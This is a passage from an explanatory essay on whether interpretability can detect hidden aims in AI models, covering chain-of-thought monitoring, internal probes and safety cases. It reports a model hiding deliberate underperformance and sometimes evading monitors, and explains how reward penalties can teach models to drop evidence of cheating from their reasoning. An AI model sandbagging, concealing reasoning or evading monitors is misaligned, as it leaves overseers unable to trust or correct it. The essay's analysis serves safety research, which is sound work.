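Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units and strengthens or weakens them without working out the circuits. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 a few months later used a similar approach. That steering counts against their view that interpretability had produced almost nothing, but supports their argument that safety work can proceed without understanding a model's mechanisms.

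### Can anyone prove that a hidden aim is absent?

Nanda's objection is more limited. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he sets out an argument that he used to accept:

1. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can produce whatever outputs people want to see.
2. Faking its internal processes seems much harder.
3. Therefore people have to look inside to know whether the model is safe.

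Nanda accepts that tests of outputs are unreliable, but thinks people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability's best tools leave errors, and networks mix many concepts in the same units. Showing that something is absent is also difficult, because a researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

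Understanding 99.99% of a model could still leave a lot unexplained. In the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the remaining 0.01% would be 160 million weights, enough for 3,200 circuits the size of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. This is only a rough indication of scale, because understanding doesn't divide up evenly by weight.

Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a possible standard for a reliable safeguard. He doesn't expect either approach to reach this for superintelligence without a breakthrough, though he says he isn't very confident and that AI systems doing the research could change this. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, and interpretability probably wouldn't be his top choice for the first very powerful systems.

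One reply is that people could run only the part of the model they understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception hidden there. Replacement, one of the stricter tests of an explanation, would then become a safety measure. Another reader objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the small parts they cover. Nanda worried that a reconstruction can carry over things nobody has understood, because the exact sizes of its values may matter in ways its labels don't capture. He also wasn't sure that many pieces that make sense separately would be safe together.

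Another commenter in the same discussion thought people might not need to find every circuit. If each model helps to train the next, it could be enough to know whether deception is rising or falling with each generation. This would be much easier, provided the measurement keeps working as the models change.

### The turn to practical goals

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team cites disappointing progress, including its own, and several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its function, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the removed part did. Models also now act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes the whole computation much more complicated than a single pass through the layers.

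The team now starts from a practical problem and chooses a measurable task that resembles it, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries simple methods before complicated ones. Sparse autoencoders, despite the work that has gone into them, did not beat the two-prompt steering vector at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

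A measurable task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states that it should lie. The detector would score very well on a test full of such statements but fail when the model lied without making one in its reasoning.

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new approach achieves neither of its two aims properly, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score. It also warns that a program that puts internal values into words can describe reasoning that never happened. That warning is fair, but the post separates the two aims too sharply, since DeepMind's tasks include predictions that are likely to be right only if the explanation behind them is correct.

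Others still think much fuller understanding is possible. ARC is working upwards from networks with a few hundred weights, and Gao and colleagues train models to be readable from the start. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, like an MRI for AI. Anthropic aims to detect most problems reliably by 2027. It had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

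Google DeepMind accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and doesn't want it to stop. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many people should work on it and whether they should have to show practical results along the way.

### Reading the model's reasoning

People or other programs can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out, without knowing anything about its weights. The chain of thought is most informative on hard problems, because a long calculation has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the written text is the most convenient place. On an easy task, the model can do the work inside its layers and write nothing informative.

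In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes got past the company's monitors. OpenAI saw no evidence that it conceals messages in ordinary-looking text. Monitorability declined at most output lengths, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

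OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors rely partly on the written reasoning, and this has become less revealing, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that they no longer detect.

Astra's architecture may make the problem worse in later models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the internal values through the same layers several times. A 60-layer model that ran its layers four times per token would do 240 layers of calculation for each token it writes. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until none of the important reasoning appears in words.

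Training can also damage the written reasoning directly. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the text mentions cheating, the optimiser can reduce the penalty by making the model cheat less or by making it mention cheating less. The second change leaves the cheating in place and removes the evidence. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

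### Simple checks on internal values

Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal values, can help monitor it when its text is uninformative. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them, and he calls them simple and boring but effective. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to check the internal activity at every token the model produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors.

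The second stage is necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 runs in a million involve a real violation, and a classifier catches nine of them but flags one in 1,000 of the others. It produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, but the investigators have only about 1,000 runs to examine instead of a million.

A probe doesn't explain why the model acts as it does, and it usually finds only what its makers trained it to find. The three main substitutes for a full explanation therefore have different weaknesses:

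| Method | What it can detect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Any bad behaviour that occurs during a test | The model recognises the test, or the test omits the relevant situation |
| Reading the written reasoning | Plans the model writes down, including ones nobody expected | The reasoning happens inside the layers, or training has made the text less revealing |
| Internal probes | Patterns that resemble known examples | The problem is new, or the examples were unlike real cases |

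### What partial understanding adds

Developers increasingly try to combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the phase of training that uses rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In the guidelines, OpenAI also tells developers to track whether models recognise tests, set levels at which work must stop, and hide models' written reasoning from automated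 graders.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. At the end of that month, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. These measures require some reason to believe that the monitoring works, but not a complete account of the model's algorithm.

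A partial look inside a model helps more if it fails in different cases from the other methods. Suppose tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and monitoring of the written reasoning misses one in five. If their failures are unrelated, one dangerous model in 50 gets past both. Adding a probe that also misses one in five reduces this to one in 250, if its failures are unrelated to theirs. But if the probe misses every model that the other two both miss, the figure stays at one in 50, even though adding the probe makes people more confident.

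There is reason to expect some overlap between the failures of tests and probes. Researchers often train a probe on examples of deception that the model's outputs or written reasoning revealed, so the probe may learn to recognise only the kind they could already see. In the steering of Sonnet 4.5, internal evidence clearly corrected the tests, and obtaining it required very little understanding of the model. Nobody has measured how much the failures overlap for hidden aims that arise in ordinary training, because that would require a set of models known to have such aims. Experiments with planted flaws can provide an estimate if those flaws are similar enough to natural ones.
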